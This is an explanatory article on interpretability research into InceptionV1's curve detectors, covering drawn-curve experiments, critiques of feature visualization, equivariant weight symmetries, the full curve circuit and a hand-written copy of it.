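This is good evidence that the neurons detect the same feature at different orientations, but weaker evidence that the feature is a curve. A neuron that detects whole clocks would have kept firing, because a clock stays round as it turns, but one that detects a section of a clock's rim, including its markings, would have behaved just as the curve detectors did. Rotation also leaves a curve's radius unchanged, so rotating the photographs couldn't show how much variation in shape the neurons tolerate.

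### Drawn curves and angles

The team wrote a program that drew simple curves of any orientation and radius. Visual neuroscientists have long used artificial stimuli in this way. The team plotted each neuron's responses as a heatmap, with orientation on one axis and curvature on the other.

The drawings that excited the neurons most, up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation on the dataset, had an orientation and curvature similar to those of the feature visualizations. The drawings contain no clocks, wheels or other objects, so the curve itself must be enough to make the neurons fire. This tests causality more directly than the photographs do. Changing the drawings' colours and filling in some of the shapes had little effect on the neurons' activations, which is consistent with the results from the photographs.

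The region of strong responses on the heatmap was roughly triangular. Tight curves excited a neuron over a wider range of orientations than gentle ones, because a tight curve turns through more directions. A full circle contains curves of every orientation. A straight line contains no curves, but the neurons still responded partially to straight edges within a narrow range of orientations. The team treated these edges as curves of infinite radius.

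This raised the possibility that the neurons respond to any shape with the right slant. To check, the team drew angles, each made of two straight segments. The heatmap showed two lines of activation, one for each segment, marking the drawings in which that segment was tangent to the neuron's preferred curve. The response was strongest where the two lines met, because there the angle as a whole came closest to the preferred curve. The team then rounded the angles in stages, and the peak response rose at each stage until the angle had become an arc. The neurons thus respond partially to pieces of a curve and most strongly to the whole curve.

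The heatmaps also showed thin wisps extending from the triangles, where a tiny change in orientation or curvature dramatically changed the activation. The responses to two drawings that a person could barely tell apart could differ by several standard deviations. The team called the neurons fragile because of this serious weakness. They added that other families have the same problem, starting with the edge detectors in the second layer, and that the many possible changes to individual pixels probably include worse cases.

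Their reply puts the weakness in context but doesn't remove it. A neuron can prefer curves and still measure them unreliably. These neurons are general in the sense that a broad range of curves excites them, but they may not respond similarly to all curves that look the same to a person.

### Radial tuning curves and the gaps between neurons

Heatmaps for ten neurons take up a lot of space, so Cammarata devised a more compact diagram, the radial tuning curve. On this circular chart, the direction from the centre represents a curve's orientation, and the distance from the centre shows how strongly the neuron responded.

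*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes one way to compute it. A program draws curves at many angles and curvatures and records the neuron's maximum activation anywhere in each image. For each angle, it keeps the highest value among all images at that angle. For example, if curves at 40 degrees produce responses of 2, 15 and 9 standard deviations at three different curvatures, the chart has a point 15 units from the centre in the 40-degree direction.

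A neuron has one petal for each orientation it prefers, and a narrow petal means the neuron is selective. When all members of a family share one chart, their petals should form a full ring, and an empty sector means no neuron responds well to curves facing that way. Because the method keeps only the highest value, it hides some failures. In the example, the petal would be just as long if the other two curvatures had produced no response.

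The ring for the ten curve detectors has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The team's partial explanation was that mixed3b also contains "double curve" neurons, such as 3b:359, which respond to curves at two different orientations and help fill the gaps. Gorton repeated the tests with drawn curves and found the same gaps. Gorton also found that sparse autoencoders (small networks that separate overlapping signals) recover features for several of the missing orientations.

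Gorton repeated the work using a copy of InceptionV1 in a different software library. She found that one of the copy's normalisation layers differed slightly from the original, which changed the model's behaviour significantly, so she corrected it to make sure she was studying the same network.

The family claim therefore needs some qualification. The ten neurons aren't evenly spaced at 36-degree intervals, so their coverage is uneven, although *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) repeats the sweep through all orientations and describes them as jointly covering the full circle. The double curve neurons don't fully replace the missing detectors. A double curve neuron's activation alone doesn't indicate which of its two orientations is present, so later layers would need other neurons to tell them apart.

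### Criticism of feature visualization

Cammarata's team considered feature visualization strong evidence about what causes a neuron to fire. They wrote that feature visualization and dataset examples together are usually enough to understand the main function of a neuron family at a glance. Other researchers have tested these claims, often on InceptionV1.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured how much the images help people. Participants saw reference images for a unit of InceptionV1, then chose which of two photographs would excite it more. With synthetic reference images from feature visualization, they were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With photographs that strongly excite the unit, they were right 92% of the time and answered several seconds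 faster. People who already knew about feature visualization did no better than newcomers.

This task required people to recognise what a unit responds to, but not what causes the response. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested the causal claim more directly. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a unit, each with a 90×90-pixel square covered in a different place, and chose the copy that still excited the unit more. They were right 68% of the time with synthetic images as references, 66% to 67% with photographs or the other alternatives, and 60% with no reference images. Feature visualization therefore had no clear advantage over photographs in the task where a causal method should have helped most.

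These results are about units in general. Zimmermann and colleagues took their units from the 3×3 and pooling branches, while the curve detectors are all in the 5×5 branch. Both studies also measured what people learn from the images, and people can fail to learn from an accurate image. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked whether the images are accurate.

Geirhos and colleagues first built a network designed to produce misleading feature visualizations. They added a small classifier that could tell photographs from feature visualizations with 99.49% accuracy, and used its output to switch between two units, such as one that detects feathers and one that detects donuts. The combined unit responded to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualization showed a donut. They did this for the whole last layer of InceptionV1, so that every unit displayed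 the visualization of a different one. The network's top-1 accuracy, the share of test images it labeled correctly on its first guess, fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Nobody tampered with the curve detectors, so this demonstration shows only that the method can fail. The second experiment used the ordinary InceptionV1. Geirhos and colleagues visualized units in the last layer, where each unit has a known class, and compared how the network processed the resulting images with how it processed photographs. If a synthetic "cat" activates the cat unit for the same reasons as a photograph of a cat, both should activate similar units in earlier layers. Through the first two thirds of the layers, synthetic and real cats produced activations about as similar as those of unrelated classes. The similarity rose only in the last third.

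Geirhos and colleagues' third argument is mathematical. A feature visualization approximates the input at which a function reaches its maximum. Very different functions can share the same maximum and minimum, so these values don't determine how a unit responds to other inputs. They proved that no method of interpreting these extremes can guarantee better predictions of those responses than always guessing the midpoint between the two values, unless one already knows a great deal about the function. They recommended feature visualization for exploring a network, but not for confirming a hypothesis.

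Later methods try to make the images more natural. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) guides the optimization with statistics from the features of real images. But a realistic image doesn't necessarily show accurately what the network has learned. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that a visualization may have to depart from natural images to expose a spurious feature. The mathematical objection also applies to realistic images if the method looks only for the strongest response.

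This weakens some of the four claims about the curve detectors more than others. The comparison with photographs used units in the last layer, and the image for such a unit has to pass through the whole network. Curve detectors are much closer to the pixels, so there are fewer layers in which the processing could diverge. That is a reason to expect a better result for them, but it would need to be tested. The same check could be run on 3b:379 by comparing the mixed3a activations produced by its feature visualization with those produced by photographs of curves.

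The claim that curves cause these neurons to fire is well supported even without feature visualization. The drawings isolate the curve from its usual surroundings, and the sampled photographs show that the preference also appears in natural images. Neither would be enough alone, because the network might respond differently to drawings than to photographs, and in photographs the neurons might be responding to objects that contain curves, such as clocks, rather than to the curves themselves. The criticism of feature visualization hardly affects the claims about generality and the family, which rest mainly on drawings and rotated photographs.

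The claim of purity would lose the most support without feature visualization, which both the diversity test and the attribution pictures use. The main remaining evidence would be Cammarata's labels, which leave 45% of the expected activation outside the two curve categories. Olah and colleagues conceded that their arguments couldn't fully exclude a second kind of stimulus, and claimed only that any such stimulus must be rare or cause weaker activations. They thought the combined evidence met the standards of neuroscience.

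### Similar neurons in other networks

By 2020, Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they had examined in detail. They listed AlexNet, VGG19, ResNetV2-50, InceptionV3 and the Places365 models among the networks that share some of InceptionV1's low-level features. Such features also formed repeatedly in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch on ImageNet. Hints of curve detectors had appeared in published figures as early as 2013.

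They called this evidence anecdotal because they hadn't yet spent enough time comparing networks to answer confidently. Drawn curves could make the comparison stricter. Researchers could run the same drawings through every network and directly compare the neurons' preferred orientations, their tolerance for different radii and the positions of any gaps, without judging whether two feature visualizations look alike.

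## Rotated copies and symmetric weights (2020)

Cammarata sorted his 800 images for only one of the ten curve detectors, 3b:379. Extending his results to the other nine requires a reason to think the whole family works the same way. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued that many neurons in InceptionV1 are transformed copies of one another, and that the weights between them have a matching symmetry. If so, someone who understands one member of a family can work out the rest by rotating it.

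### Equivariance

A function $f$ is equivariant if transforming its input has the same effect as transforming its output in a corresponding way:

$$f(g\cdot x) = g\cdot f(x)$$

Here $x$ is the input and $g$ is any transformation from a group, a set of transformations that also contains their combinations and inverses. The transformation can act differently on the two sides. In a convolutional network, for example, shifting the image shifts every activation map, apart from small effects of striding and pooling.

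For the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues take $g$ from the cyclic group $Z_{10}$, which contains the ten rotations by multiples of 36 degrees. The function $f$ returns the activations of the ten detectors at one position in the image. On the left of the equation, $g$ rotates the image around that position, and on the right it moves each activation to the detector for the next orientation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a curve at 36 degrees produces the activations

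$$(0.3,\; 1,\; 0.3,\; 0,\; 0,\; 0,\; 0,\; 0,\; 0,\; 0)$$

If the family is equivariant, rotating the image by 36 degrees produces

$$(0,\; 0.3,\; 1,\; 0.3,\; 0,\; 0,\; 0,\; 0,\; 0,\; 0)$$

One could write down the second list without running the network again. Invariance is the special case where the output doesn't change, as with a circle detector that fires equally however the image is rotated.

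The responses to rotated photographs in *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) fit this equation only approximately, because the family has gaps. If the third detector in the example were missing, the rotated curve would produce two weak responses and no strong one. The features Gorton recovered suggest that some of these gaps come from looking only at single neurons.

The curve detectors are also unevenly spaced. Olah and colleagues illustrated the weights with four detectors 90 degrees apart. Ten evenly spaced detectors would be 36 degrees apart, and no two of them could differ by 90 degrees because 90 isn't a multiple of 36. $Z_{10}$ is therefore an idealised description of the family.

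Rotation is only one of the transformations that relate neurons in InceptionV1. Line detectors also come in rotated copies, but they only need to cover 180 degrees. Circle detectors come in many sizes, usually in different layers. Some color detectors differ only in hue. Color contrast detectors, which respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other, vary in both hue and orientation. Moving 180 degrees around the color wheel swaps the two hues, which has the same effect as rotating the detector by 180 degrees. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common and left-right mirror images more common.

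Olah and colleagues also include looser cases, such as dog-head detectors for short and long snouts. No simple operation on an image turns one breed's snout into another's, so the group definition doesn't strictly apply.

### The same symmetry in the weights

For a family to be equivariant, something in its weights has to produce the matching behaviour. Let $T$ be the operation that replaces each neuron with its transformed copy. The condition is

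$$W_{a\to b} = W_{T(a)\to T(b)}$$

so two pairs of neurons have the same weight if they stand in the same relation to each other. Convolution already guarantees this for shifts, because the network applies one kernel everywhere. Nothing in InceptionV1's design guarantees it for rotations.

For rotations, the positions inside the kernel have to turn as well. If $p$ is a position in the grid between $a$ and $b$, and $R$ rotates positions around the centre, the condition becomes

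$$W_{a\to b}(p) = W_{T(a)\to T(b)}(Rp)$$

To see why this is enough, suppose the earlier layer is already equivariant. After the image rotates, neuron $T(a)$ has the activation at $Rp$ that $a$ used to have at $p$. The total for the later neuron $T(b)$, leaving out the bias, is then

$$\sum_{a,p} W_{T(a)\to T(b)}(Rp)\,a(p) = \sum_{a,p} W_{a\to b}(p)\,a(p)$$

which is the total that $b$ had before the rotation. If the two neurons also have equal biases, the ReLU gives them the same activation, and the later layer is equivariant too.

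The four curve detectors 90 degrees apart show this pattern. There are sixteen grids from four early detectors to four full ones. In the following table, grids with the same letter should be rotated copies of each other:

| Early curve bulges | Full curve: up | Full curve: right | Full curve: down | Full curve: left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | A | B | C | D |
| right | D | A | B | C |
| down | C | D | A | B |
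| left | B | C | D | A |

The A grids on the diagonal connect detectors with the same orientation, and their weights are excitatory along the curve. The C grids connect detectors with opposite orientations, and their weights are inhibitory along the curve. From one full detector to the next, the excitatory input comes from a different early detector and the arc of weights turns by 90 degrees. In the earlier toy grid, the arch ran across row 2 and ended in row 3. A quarter turn clockwise makes it run down column 4 and end in column 3, which matches a curve that bulges to the right.

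A quarter turn moves every cell of a square grid exactly onto a cell, but a turn of 36 degrees doesn't, so even ideal copies at that angle could have only approximately matching weights. Olah and colleagues chose the four detectors for their clean weights and even spacing, to make the pattern easy to see, so the other detectors in the family probably match less closely.

Because both families rotate, the weight between two detectors in this circuit depends on the difference between their orientations. Olah and colleagues call it an equivariant→equivariant circuit. They found a simpler one among detectors that respond to one hue in the centre and the opposite hue around it. Detectors with the same hue excite each other across layers, those with slightly different hues inhibit each other, and the weights between very different hues are close to zero.

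### Building an oriented family from unoriented parts

If the earlier neuron $a$ responds the same way at every orientation, then $T(a)$ is just $a$, and the condition reduces to

$$W_{a\to b}(p) = W_{a\to T(b)}(Rp)$$

In an invariant→equivariant circuit, all members of the later family use the same inputs, with the weights rotated to different angles. The clearest example is the high-low frequency detectors, a family of fifteen neurons in mixed3a. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes how researchers found them during a systematic survey of the early layers. The researchers hadn't expected such a feature, so it was a useful test of whether circuits could explain surprising neurons.

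The weights suggest that a high-low frequency detector gets its orientation by combining unoriented texture detectors on opposite sides, rather than by combining earlier detectors that already respond to a change of texture in one direction. Most of the strong inputs from conv2d2 to neuron 110 either excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the reverse. The same two groups of inputs appear for the other detectors in the family, with the pattern at a different angle.

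To check the groups, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers as a sum of a few simple patterns. Each pattern consisted of positive coefficients for earlier neurons and a grid showing where those neurons excite or inhibit the detector. Two patterns captured most of the structure. When the researchers drew textures with a single frequency, one group of neurons responded to fine textures and the other to coarse ones, and neither group's response depended much on the texture's orientation.

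A small invented version shows how the parts fit together. Let the weights from the fine-texture group be

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 2 & 0 & -2 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and let those from the coarse-texture group be $-H$. If every cell on the left has fine texture with activation 1 and every cell on the right has coarse texture with activation 1, each group contributes 4 and the total is 8. Swapping the sides gives −8, which the ReLU turns into 0. Fine texture everywhere gives $4 - 4 = 0$. Turning both grids clockwise by 90 degrees puts the positive fine-texture weights in the top row, which makes a detector for fine detail above and coarse texture below. No new inputs are needed.

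The weights from neuron 181 in conv2d2 to neuron 70, one of the detectors, matched the pattern for fine texture. Neuron 181 had seemed to contradict the account above because it already responds to a contrast between textures, so it might have contributed its own orientation. In that case, the weights should have formed a positive stripe down the middle, where the boundary lies.

The narrow layer of 1×1 kernels between conv2d2 and mixed3a forces many inputs through a few channels, which may partly explain why the two groups are so distinct in InceptionV1. But the same method found a fine and a coarse group in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, including networks without this bottleneck. In AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, the detectors appeared between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. These similarities are stronger evidence for universality than similar-looking neurons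 alone, because they include how the neurons are built as well as what they respond to.

High-low frequency detectors may also have a counterpart in animals. Neuroscientists had suggested to Olah and colleagues that artificial networks might predict this feature before anyone found it in biology. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, recorded from mouse neurons, trained models to predict their responses, and used the models to generate dissimilar images that should all excite the same neuron. They then tested the predictions in living mice. The images revealed neurons whose receptive fields have two parts, one for a fine texture that can shift position and one for a fixed coarse pattern.

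Andreas Tolias of Stanford University said in a University of Göttingen statement that such signals help separate an object from its background. High-low frequency detectors serve a similar purpose in InceptionV1, where they mainly feed object-boundary detectors. The match isn't exact, because the coarse side of the mouse neurons favours a particular pattern, while InceptionV1's coarse-texture group responds to low frequencies more generally.

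### Circles and evolutes

The reverse construction removes orientation. If the later neuron $b$ is invariant, then $T(b)$ is $b$, and every member of the earlier family must connect to it with a rotated version of the same grid:

$$W_{a\to b}(p) = W_{T(a)\to b}(Rp)$$

Circle detectors combine curves in this way. A curve that bulges upward excites the circle detector at the top of its receptive field, one that bulges to the right excites it on the right, and so on around the ring. Rotating a circle moves each piece into another's place, so the total excitation stays the same.

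Evolute detectors are neurons that use the curve detectors to respond to curves facing away from the middle. Olah and colleagues borrowed the name from geometry. An upward-bulging curve at the bottom excites an evolute detector, and the preferred shape resembles a star whose sides bend inward.

These equivariant→invariant circuits recur at several sizes. Tiny curves in conv2d2 form a small circle detector in mixed3a, and the full curve detectors in mixed3b form a large one in mixed4a. Early curves in mixed3a form a medium evolute detector in mixed3b, and the full curve detectors form a large one in mixed4a. Someone who understands one circle circuit can recognise the other, even though the neurons and layers are different.

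The circle detectors are also evidence that the curve detectors detect curves. If these neurons responded to clock rims instead, it would be strange for a general circle detector to use them, and stranger still for each rotated copy to have positive weights exactly where its part of a circle belongs.

A circuit can be invariant to one transformation and equivariant to another. For example, color contrast detectors excite a line detector when the colors differ across the line and inhibit it when they change along the line. These weights rotate with the line detector but don't depend on hue.

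### Dog heads facing left and right

The same ideas apply to a much more complicated feature, the dog head. ImageNet includes about a hundred kinds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many neurons for their heads. The dog-head circuit spans four layers, with separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads. It ends in a pose-invariant neuron, which responds to a dog's head whichever way it faces.

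The transformation here is a horizontal flip, so there are only two cases. If the symmetry were exact, the connections within the left-facing pathway would be mirror images of those within the right-facing one, and each pathway would inhibit the other equally. In a toy version, let $l$ and $r$ be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head. The pathways and the final neuron then compute

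$$L = \max(0,\; l-r), \qquad R = \max(0,\; r-l), \qquad U = L + R$$

If only one kind of evidence is present at strength 1, $U$ is 1. If both are present at strength 1, $L$ and $R$ are both 0, and so is $U$. This is XOR, "one or the other but not both". A simpler detector that added $l$ and $r$ would give 2 when both are present, and could fire at a jumble of eyes, snouts and fur.

Olah and colleagues found the real circuit striking because the network could have relied on the jumble instead. They said only that the circuit's behaviour had some XOR-like properties. The parts of a head can also affect later head detectors more directly, bypassing the two pathways, so conflicting evidence may not cancel completely.

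The positions of the weights support the interpretation. A head contributes to a head-and-neck neuron's activation only when it is on the correct side for that neuron's direction. In the final step, the regions that excite the pose-invariant neuron extend from the centre in different directions for left-facing and right-facing heads, so the snouts meet at the same point. The interpretation also fits the earlier experiment, in which removing a right-facing head and neck detector caused errors on animals facing right. Given the symmetry, removing the left-facing counterpart should cause similar errors on animals facing left.

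Olah and colleagues call this arrangement "unioning over cases". In a much simpler example, a neuron in the second layer combines detectors for edges that are lighter on the left with detectors for edges that are lighter on the right, so it responds to either. Unioning over cases and equivariance are both circuit motifs, recurring patterns that they named after similar patterns in biological networks. They suggested that motifs might eventually matter more than individual circuits, because understanding a motif helps with every circuit that contains it.

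### A network forced to have rotated copies

Engineers can also build such symmetries into a network. A fully connected network trained on images learns the same edge filters at many positions, and convolution removes the need to learn each copy separately. In 2011, Bergstra, Courville and Bengio extended the idea with a model that shifted, rotated and scaled a single Gabor filter. In 2016, Cohen and Welling introduced group equivariant convolutional networks, which tie the weights in the hidden layers so that the matching condition holds by construction.

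This gave Olah and colleagues a way to test their reading of InceptionV1. If its families really consist of rotated copies of one feature, a network that has to use rotated copies might learn the same features. They trained a network loosely modelled on InceptionV1 on ImageNet. Half of its neurons had to come in 16 rotations, and the other half had to be invariant to rotation. In the layer corresponding to mixed3b, they found counterparts of four large families:

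- curve detectors
- boundary detectors, which combine several cues to find the edge of an object
- divot detectors, which respond to sharp curves that stick out
- oriented fur detectors, which respond to fur parting in a particular direction

They did not try to tune the network, and described its test accuracy as "abysmal". They still considered the result a successful prediction and a useful check on whether qualitative researchers were fooling themselves.

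The design forced this network to have rotated copies, so the finding is what those copies detect. Nothing in the design required curves or parted fur, and their appearance suggests that these features are useful for ImageNet when a network can have them at every orientation. The features look like ones in InceptionV1, but that doesn't establish that similar circuits produce them. Some resemblance is also less surprising because the network was modelled on InceptionV1 and trained on the same photographs. And because the network classified so badly, the experiment can't show that one with enforced rotations would keep these families once it performed well.

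### How much work the symmetry saves

One estimate is that equivariance reduces the amount to understand in the curve circuit by a factor of about 50, from around 50,000 parameters to the equivalent of about 1,000.

Rotation between two families of ten accounts for only part of this saving. Such families have 100 grids between them, but if the symmetry is exact, only the difference in orientation matters, which leaves ten distinct grids, a tenfold saving. Mirror symmetry reduces the ten to six, a saving of about 17 times, because an early curve turned 36 degrees clockwise from the full curve should have the mirror image of the weights of one turned 36 degrees the other way. Reaching 50 would take further savings, for instance from larger families in the earlier layers or from neurons that differ only in color. The figure of 50 is best taken as a rough indication of scale.

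Researchers also have to find the families before symmetry can save them any work. Olah and colleagues wrote that this can take a lot of effort because it means going through the neurons one at a time. They hoped that an architecture with the right symmetries built in could remove this step and make early vision another ten times simpler to understand. In an ordinary network, a copy may have slightly different connections or a small exception of its own, and a researcher who studies only one neuron in the family and rotates the result would miss these differences.

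## From edges to curves: the full circuit and a hand-written copy (2021)

The arcs of positive weights between early and full curve detectors are only the last step of the curve circuit. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Olah and four colleagues traced the circuit back to the input pixels, then tested their account by writing the weights of a second network by hand.

The circuit needs several layers because a short piece of a large curve is almost straight. A curve with a radius of 60 pixels turns slightly less than one degree per pixel of length. Over 7 pixels, the width of a first-layer kernel, it turns about 7 degrees, which is hard to tell from a straight edge. Over 19 pixels, the most that a neuron in conv2d2 covers, it turns about 18 degrees. The widest receptive fields in mixed3a cover about 56 degrees of the curve, and those in mixed3b about 87. The first layers can therefore find only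 short, nearly straight pieces, and later layers have to combine them.

### Five layers and one rule

| Layer | Families in the circuit | Main shape inputs |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Gabor filters | pixels |
| conv2d1 | complex Gabors | Gabor filters of similar orientation |
| conv2d2 | proto-lines, tiny curves | complex Gabors |
| mixed3a | lines, early curves | proto-lines, tiny curves |
| mixed3b | full curves | lines, early curves |

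The Gabor filters in conv2d0 nearly always come in pairs, with one filter's weights the negative of the other's. If the first filter's total at some position is $g$, the pair's outputs after the ReLU are $\max(0,g)$ and $\max(0,-g)$. A neuron in conv2d1 that adds the two gets $|g|$, so it responds to an edge regardless of which side is light. These neurons are the complex Gabors, which resemble the "complex cells" of the visual cortex. They combine several filters of similar orientation, so they also tolerate small shifts in the edge's position.

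About a quarter of the 192 neurons in conv2d2 are proto-lines, which respond more strongly to a single longer line than to a patch of parallel stripes. The layer also has tiny curve detectors, which combine short edges at slightly different angles. Both types also fire moderately when their shape is incomplete.

The network then combines proto-lines into longer lines and the early curves of mixed3a, and combines these into the full curves of mixed3b. Cammarata studied the lines in detail, found a separate variety called cliff lines, and traced how later layers use them.

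The tangent pattern between early and full curves repeats in every step from conv2d2 upward. An earlier shape excites a later one from positions along the later one's tangent. For a straight line, the tangent is the line itself, so short lines in a row excite a longer line. A curve's tangent changes direction along its length, so each part needs a line or an early curve at a different angle. The rule can't apply to conv2d1, because its 1×1 kernels have only one position.

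The shape neurons compute more than shape. Cammarata also traced how they take in increasingly sophisticated inputs for texture and for cosmetic properties such as color. Those inputs matter for judging the hand-written copy.

### Turning the rule into weights

The tangent rule is specific enough to write as a formula. The following version is invented, but it shows how a program could fill in the weights. Let $\alpha$ be the angle of an earlier line detector, and let $\varphi(p)$ be the angle of the curve's tangent at position $p$ in the kernel. For positions along the curve, set

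$$w(p) = \cos\big(2(\alpha - \varphi(p))\big)$$

The weight is 1 if the line runs along the tangent, 0 if it is 45 degrees off and −1 if it crosses the tangent at a right angle. The factor of 2 is there because a line looks the same after half a turn.

Take an arch with three positions. Its tangent rises at 45 degrees on the left, is level at the top and falls at 45 degrees on the right. The formula gives these weights:

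| Earlier line detector | Left end | Top | Right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| rising to the right | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| horizontal | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| falling to the right | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| vertical | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Suppose each line detector has activation 1 when its line is present, and the later neuron has a bias of −0.5. An arch has a rising line on the left, a horizontal line at the top and a falling line on the right, for a total of $3 - 0.5 = 2.5$. A straight horizontal line adds only the middle weight, for a total of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. A curve that bulges downward has the slants at its two ends swapped, for a total of $-1 + 1 - 1 - 0.5 = -1.5$, which the ReLU sets to 0.

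The order of these results matches how 3b:379 responds to preferred curves, straight edges and opposing curves. *Curve Detectors* had treated weak responses to edges and angles as a natural extension of the algorithm, not as a second function of the neuron. The toy neuron shows why, responding a little to a straight line because the line matches part of the curve.

For early curves, the same formula works without the factor of 2 if both angles describe the direction in which a curve bulges. An early curve with the opposite orientation then has a weight of −1 all along the arc, as in InceptionV1. To make the next member of the family, the program adds the same angle to $\alpha$ and $\varphi$ and rotates the positions by that angle.

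### Curve neurons in four layers

Four successive layers of InceptionV1, from conv2d2 to mixed4a, contain neurons that respond to curves. *Curve Detectors* compares these neurons using drawn curves and radial tuning curves, circular charts of how strongly a neuron responds to each orientation.

Conv2d2 has two kinds of neurons that feed into later curve detectors. Concentric curve detectors respond most strongly to several small curves nested inside each other, with the same orientation but increasing radii. The team thought their tolerance for different radii helps the later curve detectors tolerate a wide range of radii too. Combed edge detectors respond to a line with several shorter lines sticking out of it at right angles, like the teeth of a comb, and also to curves.

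The curve neurons in conv2d2 respond to a range of orientations around the preferred one, and also weakly to the range 180 degrees away. The team called these weaker responses echoes. On a radial tuning curve, an echo is a small second lobe opposite the main one. The ten curve detectors in mixed3b don't have this flaw.

The early curve detectors in mixed3a no longer need nested curves and in many ways resemble the full detectors, but they still have echoes. The toy neuron suggests how an echo could arise. If its negative weights were zero, the arch would still produce 2.5, but the downward curve's total would rise from −1.5 to 0.5. The neuron would then respond weakly to this opposite curve, because both curves are level in the middle.

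The full detectors in mixed3b respond without echoes, probably because they have negative weights from opposing early curve detectors. Suppose one early detector responds at 1 to upward curves and at 0.3 to downward ones, and its opposite does the reverse. A full detector that weights the first by +1 and the second by −1 gets $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$ from an upward curve. It gets $0.3 - 1 = -0.7$ from a downward curve, so its output is 0 and there is no echo.

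Mixed4a also has several neurons that respond to curves, but the team thought most of them detect particular objects. Mixed4a is the first layer with features for three-dimensional geometry. Many of its curve neurons are in the 5×5 branch, which, according to *Branch Specialization*, seems to specialise in complex shapes and 3D geometry. That claim is not based on a count, because nobody had classified the whole layer.

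Drawn curves and photographs suggest different descriptions of neuron 406 in mixed4a. It responds to drawn curves like a detector for upward-facing curves, but with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. The photographs that excite it show the tops of cups and pans, seen from an angle. The team concluded that it is better described as a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions. The description of 3b:379 had been corrected in the opposite direction, from a clock detector to a curve detector.

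The team also used 4a:406 to show how subjective these labels can be. A cup rim is a curve, and at this depth the network's features are changing from abstract shapes to objects, so someone has to decide which description to use.

### Combing

The feature visualizations of curve detectors show short lines perpendicular to the curve, pointing both inward and outward. The team called this preference "combing" and found it in curve detectors from many models, including some trained on Places365. There is also weak evidence of it in animals. When another team ran a similar optimization on a neuron in a macaque's V4, one of the images that excited the neuron most was a round shape with lines sticking out.

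Nobody knows why combing occurs. It may reflect objects in the photographs, such as spoked wheels and clock faces with markings around the rim. It might also let the network use curve detectors to help detect fur. Neither explanation is specific to how the network builds its curve detectors.

Another possible explanation is contrast. Curves facing the wrong way inhibit curve detectors most strongly, so the detectors may work by comparing the direction of a curve with the directions around it. Lines at right angles to the curve differ most from it in direction, so they could count as more contrast than a patch of plain color.

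In the last explanation, combing is a side effect of how the network implements inhibition. A line or curve detector has to distinguish a single strong line from a texture of many parallel lines. InceptionV1 seems to do this partly with weak negative weights for parallel lines on either side. But the effect of a direct negative weight has no limit, so if the parallel lines produce three times the activation, they subtract three times as much.

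A detector for perpendicular lines offers a way to limit the loss. Edge detectors in conv2d1 already receive inhibition from edges at right angles to their own. Suppose that a perpendicular-line detector has a small resting activation of 0.4, that parallel lines of strength $x$ suppress it, and that perpendicular lines of strength $y$ excite it:

$$P = \max(0,\; 0.4 - x + y)$$

If $P$ has a weight of +1 into the curve detector, it contributes 0.4 when no other lines are present. Parallel lines can remove at most this 0.4, however strong they are. A perpendicular line with $y = 1$ raises the contribution to 1.4, so the curve detector also responds to perpendicular lines, even though the only purpose of its connection to $P$ was to inhibit it when parallel lines are present. The network would get capped inhibition without needing dedicated neurons for it.

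The team did not favour any of these explanations. They observed that combing also appears in line detectors and in practically every other shape feature that derives from lines, which suggests that wheels and clocks alone don't explain it. This pattern would be expected if combing came from a general need for contrast or from the way the network builds lines. But some straight objects, such as fences, also have perpendicular parts, so the observation doesn't settle the question.

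When the team used the curve family to trace the curves in photographs, the tracings separated curves and lines clearly, but combing made unwanted perpendicular lines stick out of them. The team thought editing the curve circuits could remove these lines. The edit would also help decide between the explanations, because if combing is only a by-product, it should be possible to replace the capped inhibition with dedicated neurons and keep the response to curves intact.

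### A network written by hand

Olah wrote the first version of the hand-made network, and Cammarata extended it for *Curve Circuits*. The team called it an "artificial artificial neural network" because it imitated InceptionV1, which was already an artificial neural network. In his 2020 talk, Olah described it as a clean-room reimplementation of hundreds of neurons across five layers. In software, engineers write a clean-room copy from a description of what a program does, without using its code. Here, a small Python program set the weights using the rules for each family, without copying any from InceptionV1.

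The copy is only partly independent of InceptionV1. Olah had been trying to explain neurons by their weights since 2018, and the ideas in the program came from studying the network, but he didn't take the weight values from it. Training a new network to detect curves would have been easier, but it would have shown only that training works. Because the copy was not trained, it could detect curves only if the description, and the choices made while writing it down, were good enough.

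The team showed drawn curves to both networks and measured how their neurons responded. The hand-written neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. Olah and colleagues had written earlier that the copy's weights "significantly mimic" the original detectors.

The copy didn't reproduce the natural detectors' robustness to color and texture, which a correct account of shape can miss. For example, suppose a black-and-white filter in the first layer adds the red, green and blue values of each pixel and computes the difference between its two sides. Pure red is (1, 0, 0) and pure green is (0, 1, 0), so both add up to 1. The filter gives 0 at a boundary between them, and no later layer can recover the edge from that output. To detect such edges, a network also needs filters that compare colors, and later neurons that combine their outputs with those of the black-and-white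 filters.

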